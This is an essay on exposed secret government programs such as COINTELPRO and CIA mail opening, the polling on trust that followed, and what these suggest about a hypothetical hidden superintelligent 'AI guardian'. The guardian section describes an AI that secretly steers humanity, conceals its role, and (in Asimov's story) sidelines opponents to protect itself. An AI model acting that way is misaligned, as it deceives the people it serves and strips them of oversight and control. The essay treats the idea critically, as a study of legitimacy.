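# Exposed secret state programs, the loss of trust that followed, and what they suggest about a hidden AI guardian

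## What counts as a secret program, an exposure and a crisis of legitimacy

Every government keeps secrets, and most citizens expect and accept some of them, such as the names of undercover agents and the fallback positions of negotiators. Occasionally, however, people learn that officials have for years run a whole program that almost nobody outside a small circle knew about. Police agents have worked to disrupt lawful political groups, for example, and doctors have withheld treatment from patients to watch a disease run its course. Officials have often defended such programs as protecting the same public they were hidden from. Historians and survey researchers have asked how these discoveries affect people's trust in the state, and whether that trust comes back. The same questions bear on an imagined artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, that secretly looks after humanity.

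### Secret programs, ordinary confidentiality and deep secrets

A *secret program* is a continuing state activity whose existence or true purpose officials hide from the people it affects. Under President George W. Bush's Terrorist Surveillance Program, for example, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the United States, listened without warrants to some international calls of people inside the country after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Exposure* is the moment when such a program becomes public knowledge, through a leak, a theft of files, journalism, an official inquiry or a confession. The surveillance program became public after Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, telephoned the *New York Times*.

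With ordinary confidentiality, the public knows what kind of thing is being withheld. The justices of the US Supreme Court, for example, discuss their cases in private, but everybody knows that the conferences take place and what they are for. The legal scholar David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, explains the difference by the idea of notice. A published executive order sets out how American officials classify and declassify documents. Citizens cannot read the classified documents, but they can read the rules and object to them, and most of what the rules cover is roughly what people would guess. The problem arises when officials use the same rules to hide something that the public never imagined, or believed it had forbidden. Whether a classified activity is ordinary confidentiality or a secret program therefore depends on whether people had fair warning that activities of that kind were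 going on.

Pozen builds on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts. A secret is *shallow* when outsiders know that someone is withholding something from them, and *deep* when they do not suspect that there is anything to know. Photographs of abused detainees are a shallow secret if the public knows that an agency holds them and refuses to release them, and a deep one if nobody outside the agency has any idea that they exist. The difference matters in practice because people can campaign or sue for something they know is missing. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010), a blog post for users of the US Freedom of Information Act, notes that requesters have trouble asking for information they do not know exists.

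Depth is a matter of degree, because a government is made up of many people who can know different things. Pozen measures it by how many people know that a secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. A CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister is about as deep as a state secret gets while only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know of it. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers makes the secret shallower, even though they are few, because they are a new kind of insider whose job is to enforce the law and who may well object. If the president then threatens in public to remove the prime minister by any means necessary, everyone can start to guess that a plot exists. An announcement the day after the killing hardly reduces the depth, because by then nobody can influence the decision.

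According to Pozen, illegal programs tend to be deeper secrets than legal ones because outsiders assume that officials follow the law. But shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct, as Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, has pointed out.

How deep a secret looks also depends on how one describes it. During the Second World War, every American could assume that the government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was building an atomic bomb. The project was a shallow secret if described as weapons research and a deep one if described as nuclear research. Pozen admits that he has no general rule for choosing the description. The same problem arises in almost any dispute over an exposed program. Defenders of a spying program, for example, can say that everyone knew the government spied, and critics can reply that nobody knew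 whom it was spying on. The opposite of a deep secret is an *open secret*, which everybody knows and no official will confirm, like the rules that could send a person to a labor camp in Stalin's Soviet Union. When a government finally admits to an open secret, citizens may learn few new facts, but they learn that they are now allowed to talk about it.

Pozen expects exposing a deep secret to damage trust more than exposing a shallow one. A deep secret doesn't reduce trust while it lasts, because nobody knows to be angry, but when it comes out, people who had no warning are more likely to feel duped. The news also tends to come out all at once. Officials who object to a deep program have few colleagues to complain to, and some go straight to the press, as Tamm seems to have done. Pozen calls this part of his argument more speculative than the rest. He says it would be hard to test because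 researchers can study deep secrets only after they have come out, and can never be sure how those compare with the ones nobody has found. The same limit applies to every historical case of exposure.

A deep secret need not be malicious. A surprise birthday party is a deep secret, and Pozen also imagines federal health officials who, to avoid a panic, keep quiet about a new virus until they know how dangerous it is. If they went further and denied the outbreak, they would be practicing *paternalistic deception*, which means deceiving people for what the deceiver judges to be their own good. Pozen grants that the silence might turn out well, but he objects that the officials have appointed themselves to decide whether avoiding a panic matters more than letting people see the evidence and take their own precautions.

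### Trust and legitimacy

Trust in government is, roughly, the expectation that officials will do what is right. *Agency trust* is trust in the particular body that ran a program, such as the FBI, and *general trust* is trust in the government or the political system as a whole. Someone who read about the warrantless wiretaps could stop trusting the National Security Agency and still expect fair treatment from the courts. *Legitimacy* is the belief among the governed that an institution has the right to rule or act, whether or not they like the results. A voter could distrust a new president she thinks is a liar but still accept the president's right to govern, pay her taxes and wait for the next election.

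The political scientist David Easton gave this difference its standard form. In a 1965 book, and again in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), he separated *specific support*, which people give to current officials in return for results, from *diffuse support*, which they give to the system itself and which does not rise and fall with each decision. He described diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill, filled by upbringing and long experience, that people draw on when a government disappoints them. Legitimacy is a form of diffuse support. Trust is harder to classify. Easton thought it could be diffuse too, but he cited work by Citrin and Elkins, who had found that survey measures of trust were strongly influenced by opinions of whoever held office.

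On this account, a scandal can destroy specific support and leave diffuse support intact. People blame the officials who gave the orders, and the system can remove those officials through an election, a trial or an impeachment. Judges or legislators who uncover the wrongdoing may even gain support. But this works only as long as people can blame someone replaceable. Easton was writing after Watergate, the burglary and cover-up that drove President Richard Nixon from office, and he asked whether Americans were passing from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents. The difference in words was small, he wrote, but the change of attitude could be "traumatic for a system". A program run by successive administrations would seem to make that change easier, because voting out the incumbent removes only the latest of the people responsible.

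A *legitimacy crisis* is a loss of belief in an institution's right to rule so deep that people withdraw their cooperation or demand a different institution. If Americans had gone from distrusting all presidents to defying their orders or calling for a constitution without a presidency, that would have been a legitimacy crisis. A low poll rating alone does not meet this definition.

Testing Easton's metaphor of a reservoir requires asking the same people the same questions for years. *The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) uses such data from a German panel survey, which ran 29 waves between October 2016 and October 2024. Its eight measures ranged from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship. As Easton's theory predicts, opinions of the people in power swung widely, while deeper attitudes stayed steadier. But the answers fell along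 a single scale, as the political scientist Pippa Norris had proposed, rather than into two kinds of support. Approval of officeholders was near one end of the scale and commitment to democratic principles was near the other.

The German data also gave little sign that damage starts with officeholders and then spreads to the system. A change in almost any of the attitudes tended to precede changes in the others, in every direction the researchers examined, and a long record of satisfaction protected people at most modestly against a new disappointment. Menzner and Schweizer studied ordinary politics in one country, not the exposure of a secret program, but their results still count against the assumption that anger at officials won't spread to the system. They also found that survey questions distinguish poorly between people when support is very low, which is the range where a legitimacy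 crisis would fall.

### How researchers measure trust

The longest record comes from asking Americans how much of the time they think they can trust the government in Washington to do what is right, which pollsters have done since 1958. People count as trusting if they answer "just about always" or "most of the time", but not if they answer "only some of the time". *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), a compilation for the Pew Research Center, puts the trusting share at 73% in 1958 and 17% in September 2025.

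The question names no agency or act, so an answer doesn't show whether the respondent was thinking of wiretaps, a war or the price of gasoline. It also doesn't measure whether people accept the government's right to rule, since a citizen who thinks Washington is usually wrong may still obey its laws willingly. Answers also depend heavily on party loyalty. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as the White House passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the trusting share fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. The national figure hides both shifts, since it fell only from 22% to 17%. Much of what the question measures is evidently specific support, which depends on who is in charge.

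The timing of the polls also makes it hard to measure the effect of an exposure. Up to 1974, Bell's series has at most one reading every two years, with six years between the first and the second, so it can't show whether trust fell only after a given revelation or was already falling. Later polls are frequent, but their results differ. In October 2008, the National Election Study found that 31% of people trusted the government, while CBS and the *New York Times* found 17%.

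Ratings of single agencies are more direct evidence. Pollsters ask whether people have a favorable view of the FBI or the CIA, or how good a job it is doing, and researchers can more easily connect a drop in that rating with the agency's own conduct. But a pollster who first asks because of a scandal has no earlier rating for comparison. It is also unclear whether the ratings measure diffuse or specific support. Murphy and Tanenhaus, who studied opinion of the Supreme Court, took diffuse support to be the belief that the court did its work impartially and competently. Easton observed that a rival classification would count this belief as a form of specific support. Similarly, a person may rate the FBI highly for catching kidnappers without having a view on whether it should be allowed to open letters.

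People give up nothing when they answer a pollster, so researchers also look at behavior, such as whether people go to the doctor, obey a new law or vote. One change they look for is a *chilling effect*, in which people give up lawful acts because they believe someone is watching them, as when a reader stops looking up articles about terrorism. People cannot react to a deep secret before they hear of it, so researchers can compare behavior before and after the exposure. But they cannot see people's motives. People may obey a law out of fear, or go to a hospital they distrust because it is the only one within reach. Easton pointed out that they may also ignore one hated law without turning against the legislature that passed it.

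### The hidden AI guardian

A *hidden AI guardian* is a hypothetical superintelligent AI that protects or steers humanity while concealing that it does so. The physicist Max Tegmark described one in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) and called it a "protector god". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it as a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI that increases human happiness only in ways that let people feel in control of their own destiny, and that hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. Tegmark's "benevolent dictator", by contrast, rules openly. Isaac Asimov had imagined something similar to the hidden guardian in "The Evitable Conflict", the closing story of *I, Robot* (1950), in which computers called the Machines guide the world economy. Members of a society hostile to the Machines keep losing their posts after small economic mishaps, and the robot expert Susan Calvin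 concludes that the Machines arrange this to protect themselves for humanity's sake. She reasons that they don't explain themselves because knowing the truth would make people unhappy and hurt their pride. Everyone in the story knows that the Machines exist but not how far they steer, so the Machines fit the definition of a secret program by their hidden purpose alone.

One argument is that discovery would ruin a hidden AI guardian's authority, because people would stop believing in its right to run their world once they learned it had deceived them about who was in charge, however well it had cared for them. The evidence offered is that states have hidden programs from their own citizens, sometimes in the name of protecting them, and lost their trust when the programs were exposed.

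## The Church Committee, COINTELPRO and the standing of the exposed agencies

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, published detailed evidence of what the FBI, the CIA and other agencies had secretly done to people in the United States. Pollsters had asked Americans about the FBI and the CIA before the inquiry and while it ran, so their polls can help estimate how much exposure damaged the agencies' public standing.

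### How the secrets came out

On March 8, 1971, a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into the bureau's office in Media, Pennsylvania, and passed the files it took to news organizations. In *US Intelligence, Domestic Surveillance, and the Time of Troubles*, David Robarge (2024), the CIA's chief historian, dates the end of COINTELPRO's secrecy to this burglary. COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was a series of covert FBI actions against domestic political groups that began in 1956. J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director, closed it down within the year. According to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, the television reporter Carl Stern and several of the targeted groups then sued for more documents. Larson (1976), in *The Intelligence 'Flap'*, complained that the Justice Department didn't look into the program until 1974, and even then relied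 on short summaries prepared by the FBI.

On December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported on the front page of the *New York Times* that the CIA had run a "massive, illegal" operation against American dissidents. The operation, CHAOS, began in 1967 because President Lyndon Johnson could not believe that so many Americans would protest the Vietnam War without foreign backing. The CIA told him within months that it had found no significant foreign support. According to Robarge, this only made the White House keener, under Johnson and later under Richard Nixon, and the CIA went on to index some 300,000 names and recruit three Americans to infiltrate dissident groups.

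President Gerald Ford appointed a commission under his vice president, Nelson Rockefeller, in early January 1975, partly to forestall Congress. On January 27 the Senate nevertheless voted 82 to 4 to hold its own inquiry, and the House set up another, later led by Otis Pike of New York. Church's committee worked mostly behind closed doors and presented a few chosen cases on national television from September, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. It did not open its sessions on the FBI's domestic work until November 18, according to the transcript in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975). The historian Dafydd Townley (2018) reports in *Spies, Civil Liberties, and the Senate* that Frederick Schwarz, the committee's chief counsel, later thought starting with the FBI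 in August would have given the inquiry more momentum. The final report came out in late April 1976.

Pozen expected deep secrets to come out all at once, but this exposure took five years. That makes its effect harder to measure, because there is no single date when the public found out.

### The campaign against Martin Luther King

Under COINTELPRO, FBI field offices proposed actions against people or groups, and headquarters approved or refused them. For the riskier methods, supervisors weighed the expected gain against the harm to the target. In the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), the agent who supervised actions against the student left says that when he judged anonymous letters accusing people of adultery, he asked what the couple's breakup would do to disrupt the movement.

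The bureau ran five such programs, against the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups" and the New Left. It added the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the nonviolent civil rights organization that King led, to the black nationalist program in August 1967, and King himself in March 1968, a month before his murder. By then the bureau's intelligence division had been working against him for more than four years. The National Archives' *Findings on MLK Assassination* contains an account of the campaign by a House committee that reinvestigated the murder in the late 1970s.

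The campaign grew out of an ordinary security investigation. In 1962 the FBI began looking into King's organization because it suspected that two of his associates were Communists. That April the bureau's Atlanta office reported that the two had no significant influence on him. Hoover still had King's name added to a list of people who might act against the national interest in an emergency. King had criticized the bureau for failing to pursue civil rights violations in the South, and several agents told the House committee that Hoover's anger at this criticism was the main cause of the feud.

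In August 1963 the FBI's intelligence analysts concluded that the Communist Party had largely failed to influence Black Americans. Hoover scolded them, writing that the memo reminded him of earlier assurances that Fidel Castro was no Communist. Right after King's "I Have a Dream" speech that month, William Sullivan, who headed their division, wrote that his staff had been wrong about Castro and that the bureau should now mark King as a danger to national security.

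Electronic surveillance started on October 24. Attorney General Robert Kennedy authorized the telephone taps, and agents also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms. They were told to listen for contacts with Communists, but collecting embarrassing personal details became a major aim. On December 23, Sullivan's staff and agents from Atlanta met in Washington to discuss how to "neutralize" King without embarrassing the bureau. Less than two weeks later, Sullivan approved a proposal to promote another Black leader in his place.

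The bureau briefed members of Congress and White House staff on King's private life, and it tried to stop institutions from giving him degrees and honors. In November 1964 Hoover told reporters that King was the country's "most notorious liar". Soon afterward King received a package containing a surveillance recording and an unsigned letter. AARC's contents list for the committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* dates the mailing to November 21. The letter gave King 34 days and told him there was "but one way out", which he and his advisers understood as a demand that he kill himself. Sullivan admitted taking part and testified that Hoover had authorized it. Sullivan had by then broken with Hoover, so the House committee treated this testimony with caution. It could not establish who was personally responsible.

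The FBI also worked through friendly journalists. Before the Poor People's March of 1968, headquarters approved an article meant to hurt King's fundraising. Reporters who accepted information about the march had to promise not to name the bureau as their source. The bureau continued trying to discredit King after his death.

Few people outside the FBI were in a position to object to any of this. The Church Committee found that the bureau had hinted to some attorneys general, and to the Cabinet in 1958, about its programs against Communists and white hate groups. The committee found no support for the claim that anyone outside the bureau had heard of the other three programs. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another said that he could not have stopped it.

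### What the committee counted

The FBI approved 2,370 COINTELPRO actions between 1956 and 1971. Some were trivial, such as mailing *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators, but others could have killed someone. In Chicago, the bureau tried to get a street gang leader to retaliate against the Black Panthers by sending him an anonymous letter claiming that they planned to murder him.

Surveillance affected far more people than these actions did. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, many of them covering more than one person. The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters between 1953 and 1973, and the FBI opened at least 130,000 between 1940 and 1966. The National Security Agency obtained copies of millions of private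 telegrams from three companies. At one point the FBI also had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

These figures measure different kinds of harm. Someone whose letter the CIA photographed might lose only their privacy, while a single COINTELPRO action could make a person lose a job or a marriage. But the figures help explain why the exposure concerned more than a few radicals. The files covered the civil rights group NAACP, which the FBI investigated for over 25 years, as well as the conservative John Birch Society and members of Congress.

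### Protection as a justification

Officials defended all this as protection. Every FBI witness the committee questioned about COINTELPRO said it was meant to deter violence. The supervisor of the black nationalist program argued that smaller groups would commit less violence, so agents tried to keep people from joining, even if neither the recruit nor the group was violent. The head of the COINTELPRO unit recalled that in the 1950s people who met an FBI agent socially would say they were glad the bureau was handling communism. He also blamed Supreme Court rulings that, in his view, had made it impossible to prosecute Communist Party members. A witness who defended the FBI's opening of mail said he had assumed that "the greater good, the national security" justified it.

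The Church Committee accepted part of this defense. It agreed that preventing violence was a proper aim and that intelligence work had stopped some bombings and caught foreign spies. But the FBI had also targeted two students for defending the use of a four-letter word. The committee concluded that agents had come to see themselves as "guardians of the status quo", and it condemned many of their methods as intolerable even against violent people. It also doubted that the public was much safer as a result. The FBI carried out over 500,000 investigations of "subversives" between 1960 and 1974, but the government prosecuted no one in those years under the laws against planning or advocating its overthrow.

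Secrecy was a separate complaint. The 120,000 Japanese Americans whom the government interned during the Second World War at least knew who had done it and could go to court. A teacher who lost a job because of an anonymous FBI letter might never suspect the government, and so would not know to sue.

In King's case the protective purpose was doubtful. A protective agency that believed Communists were using King could have warned him. An FBI official suggested this in February 1962, but Hoover refused, writing that King was "no good anyway". Instead the bureau tried to discredit the supposed target of Communist interest, which the Senate committee called a "curious tactic" in a passage quoted by Stanford University's King Institute. The House assassinations committee thought that a general fear of Communist infiltration had helped start the investigation, but that Hoover later used national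 security as "a convenient rationalization" for a personal vendetta. So anger at the treatment of King doesn't show how people would react to a secret program whose managers sincerely meant to protect them. The CIA's mail opening is a closer example, since its purpose was to learn about Soviet and Chinese intelligence, but Robarge notes that most senior CIA officers thought the results weren't worth the effort or the risk of a scandal.

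### How much standing the FBI and the CIA lost

Gallup asked people to rate the FBI from plus five to minus five and counted the top two scores as "highly favorable". The table combines readings from Carlson's *Americans Still Have Moderately Favorable Opinion of FBI* (2001) with a 1970 figure that Townley found in Gallup's published volumes.

| Date of poll | Highly favorable | Favorable overall |
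|---|---|---|
| November 1965 | 84% | 96% |
| 1970 | 71% | not given |
| July 1973 | 52% | 85% |
| October 31 to November 3, 1975 | 37% | 80% |

The highly favorable rating fell by 47 points in ten years. It had fallen 13 points by 1970, before the burglary in Media, and 32 points by July 1973, a year and a half before the Senate created the Church Committee. The decline sped up after 1970, from under three points a year to more than six. The early COINTELPRO disclosures came in that period, but so did Watergate, and the polls are too far apart to separate their effects.

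Swift's *In 1975, an FBI Under Fire* attributes the decline to the Senate committee's revelations, quoting a news release in which George Gallup mentioned the harassment of King. The dates don't support this, because Gallup's interviewers finished on November 3, two weeks before the committee's first hearing on the FBI's domestic work. The newspaper report *Esteem for Federal Bureau of Investigation drops sharply* appeared on December 4, 1975, when the hearings were in the news, which may be why the decline was linked to them. Earlier coverage of the inquiry could have contributed to the last 15 points of the fall. But Gallup did not ask the question in this form again until 2001, so the series cannot show how the King revelations affected opinion of the FBI.

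The FBI's overall favorable rating fell less. Swift gives it as 81% in 1975, while the figures in Carlson's table add up to 80%, presumably because of rounding. Most of the people who stopped rating the FBI highly still rated it favorably. Only 16% had an unfavorable view, although almost nobody had one in 1965. The FBI did worse on a stricter question. When the pollster Louis Harris asked in December 1975 how good a job it was doing, 49% answered positively and 39% negatively.

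The CIA started from a much weaker position. Gallup found that 23% of people had a highly favorable view of it in 1973 and 14% in 1975. Harris asked about the agency more often. *Poll Data Regarding the C.I.A* (Plessey, 1976), a memo to George Bush, the incoming CIA director, gives his results. In December 1974, the month of Hersh's article, 31% rated the agency's work positively and 39% negatively. In January 1975 the figures were 34% and 39%. The article therefore had no obvious immediate effect, but Harris gives only the month of the December poll, so some or all of its interviews may have taken place after the article appeared. By November 1975 the negative share had risen to 51%, while the positive share was back at 31%.

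Plessey concluded that people had moved from "not sure" to negative, which fits the fall in the undecided share from 30% in December 1974 to 18% in November 1975. But Harris interviewed different people each time, so some admirers may have turned against the agency while some undecided people came to favor it. Either way, a year of revelations produced many new critics of the CIA without reducing the number of its supporters.

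Harris's December 1975 survey also shows what people objected to. Respondents said by 80% to 7% that it was wrong for the FBI to send King a note suggesting suicide, and they condemned the CIA's dealings with the Mafia over a plot to kill Castro by 74% to 9%. Yet 48% agreed that tighter controls on the two agencies would be a mistake, while only 31% disagreed. Plessey complained that Harris had worded many questions to encourage negative answers, but the question about controls encouraged people to side with the agencies, so the bias was not all in one direction. The agencies had lost trust, but this was well short of a legitimacy crisis, since nothing in these answers suggests that most Americans disputed the agencies' right to exist or wanted to replace them.

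### The backlash against the investigators

On December 23, 1975, gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, as he returned home from a party. An Athens newspaper had printed his name and address, and the American magazine *Counterspy* had also identified him. Larson pointed out that Welch was living in a house the previous station chief had used. Townley found no evidence that the Church Committee was to blame. It had named no agents and had never mentioned Greece in its public hearings.

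The Ford administration still used Welch's death against Congress. White House press secretary Ron Nessen suggested the congressional committees had wanted to reveal agents' names. Television carried the return of his body live, and when the plane was about to arrive early, a technician asked the Air Force to keep it circling for 15 minutes. Ford arranged a burial at Arlington National Cemetery, although Welch had never served in the military. Loch Johnson, who worked for the Church Committee, recalled that letters from the public, generally friendly until then, now "overflowed with hostility".

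The historian Kathryn Olmsted, in *Challenging the Secret Government* (1996), argued that the press and the public lost their appetite for the inquiry. She thought that even after Watergate, journalists hesitated to break with their long tradition of deferring to the government on national security. The *Washington Post*, for example, had pursued Nixon, but its editorials went from supporting the investigations to questioning whether they were responsible. Mitchell Rogovin, the CIA's counsel, told Olmsted that the White House had waved Welch's death around "like a bloody shirt". The House inquiry then made matters worse for the investigators. After the House voted against publishing Pike's report, the CBS reporter Daniel Schorr gave a copy to the *Village Voice*, and much of the public argument shifted from the report's contents to who had leaked it.

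It is harder to show that Welch's death changed public opinion. Townley treats a Harris poll published on January 22, 1976, as a sign that the administration's campaign had worked, because only 38% rated the Church Committee's work positively and 40% rated it negatively. But the survey was done in December 1975 and Welch was killed late that month, so many of the interviews probably took place before the murder. Harris's table also gives no earlier rating of the committee for comparison. Some people had objected from the start. In February 1975 a woman in Idaho Falls wrote to Church that he and his colleagues were "destroying every feeling of security we as citizens might have". In the December survey, 52% agreed that so much had become public that the CIA and FBI would soon be unable to do their jobs. A person could believe this and still be appalled by the letter to King, so the public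 may have held both views at once rather than changed its mind.

### The reforms

Ford acted before the Senate committee had finished. His executive order of February 18, 1976, barred the CIA and the military's intelligence agencies from opening American mail and from experimenting with drugs on people. These rules did not apply to the FBI, but Attorney General Edward Levi issued separate guidelines for its domestic investigations in April. Hoover had run the bureau for 48 years, and Congress limited future directors to ten, a reform listed in the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee*.

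On May 19, 1976, the Senate voted 72 to 22 to create a permanent committee to oversee the intelligence agencies. It had rejected proposals for a joint oversight committee with the House by wide margins in 1956 and 1966. The House voted 227 to 171 to create its own permanent committee in July 1977. Robarge attributes the delay and the narrower margin largely to the bitterness left by Pike's inquiry.

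The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in October 1978, required the government to get a warrant from a special court before conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The court works in secret, but under a public law, so in Pozen's terms the act replaced a deep secret with a shallower one. The act shows that the backlash did not prevent reform. But Congress never passed the broader charter that the Church Committee had wanted, which would have set out in law what each agency could and could not do. That failure gives some support to Olmsted's view that Congress, too, was reluctant to challenge the president on national security.

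## How far revelations explain the fall of American trust in government, 1964 to 1980

Americans lost trust in the federal government as a whole in these years, as well as in the FBI and the CIA. In the autumn of 1964, 77% told the National Election Study, an academic survey run around federal elections, that they trusted the government in Washington always or most of the time. By the autumn of 1980, 25% said so. Nearly half of this fall happened before the public learned of the Pentagon Papers, the Watergate cover-up or the abuses that the Church Committee documented, so those revelations cannot explain all of it.

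### The fall, survey by survey

The table uses only the election studies in Bell's compilation, so that each change compares like with like.

| Election studies | Trusting share | Change in points | Main events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 to 1970 | 77% to 54% | −23 | War in Vietnam, civil rights laws, urban riots |
| 1970 to 1972 | 54% to 53% | −1 | Pentagon Papers |
| 1972 to 1974 | 53% to 36% | −17 | Watergate, oil embargo, recession |
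| 1974 to 1976 | 36% to 33% | −3 | Church Committee, fall of Saigon |
| 1976 to 1980 | 33% to 25% | −8 | High inflation, hostage crisis in Iran |

Trust fell 12 points in the first two years, to 65% in 1966, and then to 62% in 1968. The largest fall between two successive surveys was 17 points, between October 1972 and December 1974, a period that included most of the Watergate affair. Even if exposed secrets caused all of the fall between 1970 and 1976, they would account for only 21 of the 52 points lost overall.

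Trust hardly moved while the Church Committee was at work. Bell's series has no reading from 1975, but the figure was 36% in both December 1974 and February 1976, and the five polls taken during 1976 ranged from 33% to 40%. Trust could have fallen further, since it was down to 25% in 1980. Gerald Ford's replacement of Richard Nixon may have raised trust a little and hidden some of the damage the inquiry caused. Still, the CIA's negative rating rose by 12 points during 1975 without any visible fall in general trust, so people seem to have blamed the agencies without thinking any worse of the government as a whole.

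### What the Pentagon Papers and Watergate revealed

The Pentagon Papers were a classified Defense Department history of American policy in Vietnam from 1945 to 1967. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, gave it to the *New York Times*, which began publishing it in June 1971. The public already knew about the war, but the papers revealed how far presidents had misled them about it. In 1964, for example, the United States was already supporting covert raids on North Vietnam when Lyndon Johnson's administration described attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin as unprovoked. In April 1965 Johnson let the marines go on the offensive and told officials to avoid publicity about the change.

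These disclosures had little visible effect on general trust. One likely reason is that people already knew the war was going badly, and many suspected they had been misled. Journalists had been writing for years about Johnson's "credibility gap", and by 1971 most Americans told pollsters that sending troops had been a mistake. The papers also dealt with earlier presidents, not Nixon. Between 1970 and 1972, the trusting share fell from 52% to 48% among Democrats and rose from 61% to 62% among Republicans. But the surveys were two years apart, so they could have missed a short-lived drop.

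Watergate began in June 1972, when police arrested five men who had broken into the Democratic Party's headquarters. Over the next two years reporters, prosecutors and a Senate committee traced the burglary to Nixon's re-election campaign and found that his aides had paid the burglars to keep quiet. They also learned that a secret White House unit had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, looking for material to discredit Ellsberg. In August 1974 the White House released a tape on which Nixon approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within days.

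Exposure often reveals both that officials failed and that they hid the failure. In a review of research on political trust, Citrin and Stoker write that people trust someone they judge to have both integrity and competence. A lost war counts against the government's competence and lying about it counts against its integrity, but the survey question can't separate the two effects.

Watergate comes closer than Vietnam to isolating the effect of concealment, because the burglary itself harmed few people and much of the offense was the cover-up. Trust fell from 62% to 38% among Republicans and from 48% to 36% among Democrats. The usual dislike of the other party's president would not explain so large a fall within Nixon's own party. This is the best evidence in the series that discovering deception can damage general trust.

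But we can't attribute all 17 points to the deception. Arab states began an oil embargo in October 1973, and consumer prices rose by more than 10% the next year. Ford openly pardoned Nixon in September 1974, three months before the next survey. People angry about the pardon or gasoline prices could have given the same answer as people angry about the tapes.

### Miller, Citrin and the meaning of distrust

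The first major explanation of the decline attributed it to policies that everyone could see and many disliked, rather than to secrets. In *Political Issues and Trust in Government*, the political scientist Arthur Miller (1974) used surveys from 1964 to 1970 and linked growing distrust to reactions to racial integration and the Vietnam War. Most people wanted policies to the left or right of center, and they trusted the government less than the centrist minority did. Miller called those who wanted more social change "cynics of the left" and those who wanted more social control "cynics of the right". Neither group was satisfied with either party.

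Miller's explanation fits the timing of the first 23 points of the decline well. Between the surveys of 1964 and 1966, Johnson sent combat troops to Vietnam, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, and the first of the large urban riots broke out in Los Angeles. The explanation fits the later decline less well, because the last American combat troops left Vietnam in March 1973, in the middle of the period when trust was falling fastest.

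The political scientist Jack Citrin replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. His *Comment* (Citrin, 1974) compared the government to a company that had lost its credit rating, and asked whether "one good season" would restore it or whether only a drastic reorganization would do. He doubted Miller's interpretation of low trust. According to The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, Citrin thought there were several types of cynic. Some were "ritualistic" and gave cynical answers because it was customary. Others could be sincerely disgusted with the people in office and still believe in the system. Miller (1998) listed Citrin among those who denied that unpopular policies weaken support for the system.

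In *Rejoinder to "Comment" by Jack Citrin* (1974), Miller replied that the change was too serious to dismiss as ritual. The share of people who did not trust Washington to do right most of the time had doubled, from 22% in 1958 to 45% in the fall of 1972, and turnout in the 1972 presidential election was the lowest since 1948. The turnout figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because this was the first presidential election after the voting age fell to 18 nationwide, and young people vote less often than older people.

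Ritual cynicism might explain a slow drift in the answers, as complaining about Washington became more fashionable, but it seems unlikely to explain a fall of 17 points in two years, just as a president was being driven from office. There is more support for the idea that people were judging the incumbents. From 1966 to 1972, as the presidency passed from Johnson to Nixon, trust fell by 23 points among Democrats and rose by eight among Republicans. The pattern reversed under Jimmy Carter. Republicans' trust fell from 42% in October 1976 to 23% in October 1980, while Democrats' hardly changed. The last eight points of the national decline therefore seem largely to reflect Republican unhappiness with a Democratic president.

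CBS and the *New York Times* also polled trust in government before and after Carter's defeat. In March 1980, 26% trusted the government. In a poll dated November 7, three days after Ronald Reagan won the election, 39% did. Trust rose from 22% to 42% among Republicans, and even among Democrats it rose from 30% to 40%. Reagan would not take office until January, so the government had not yet become more honest or effective. But trust did not recover when Nixon left, as it should have if anger at incumbents were the whole explanation. It was 36% four months after he resigned and 35% in April 1977, when a new president from the other party was in office.

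The wording of the question also supports a milder reading of distrust. In *The Skeptical American* (2004), Cook and Gronke argue that low trust usually reflects skepticism, an unwillingness to give officials the benefit of the doubt, rather than alienation. Someone who trusts Washington "only some of the time" may be attentive to what the government does, not alienated from it. A May 2026 survey that offered a harsher option partly supports their argument: 43% of registered voters trusted the federal government only some of the time, and 31% rarely or never (Napolitan News Service, 2026). At most, only the second group's answers suggest a legitimacy crisis.

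### The economy and the long run

Economic decline can't explain the early fall in trust, because the economy wasn't declining. Unemployment fell for most of the late 1960s. The economy is a much better explanation after 1973, when oil prices jumped and inflation and unemployment rose together. Yet trust rose from 25% in October 1980 to 33% in the 1982 election study, when unemployment was at its highest since the 1930s. Inflation had come down by then, which may have helped, but these dates don't fit a simple link between prosperity and trust.

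Dalton finds the same over longer periods in *Political trust in North America*. At any given moment, people who think the economy is doing badly trust the government less, but opinions of the economy rise and fall without the lasting decline seen in trust. In an earlier study, he found only a weak relationship over time between US consumer confidence and trust in government.

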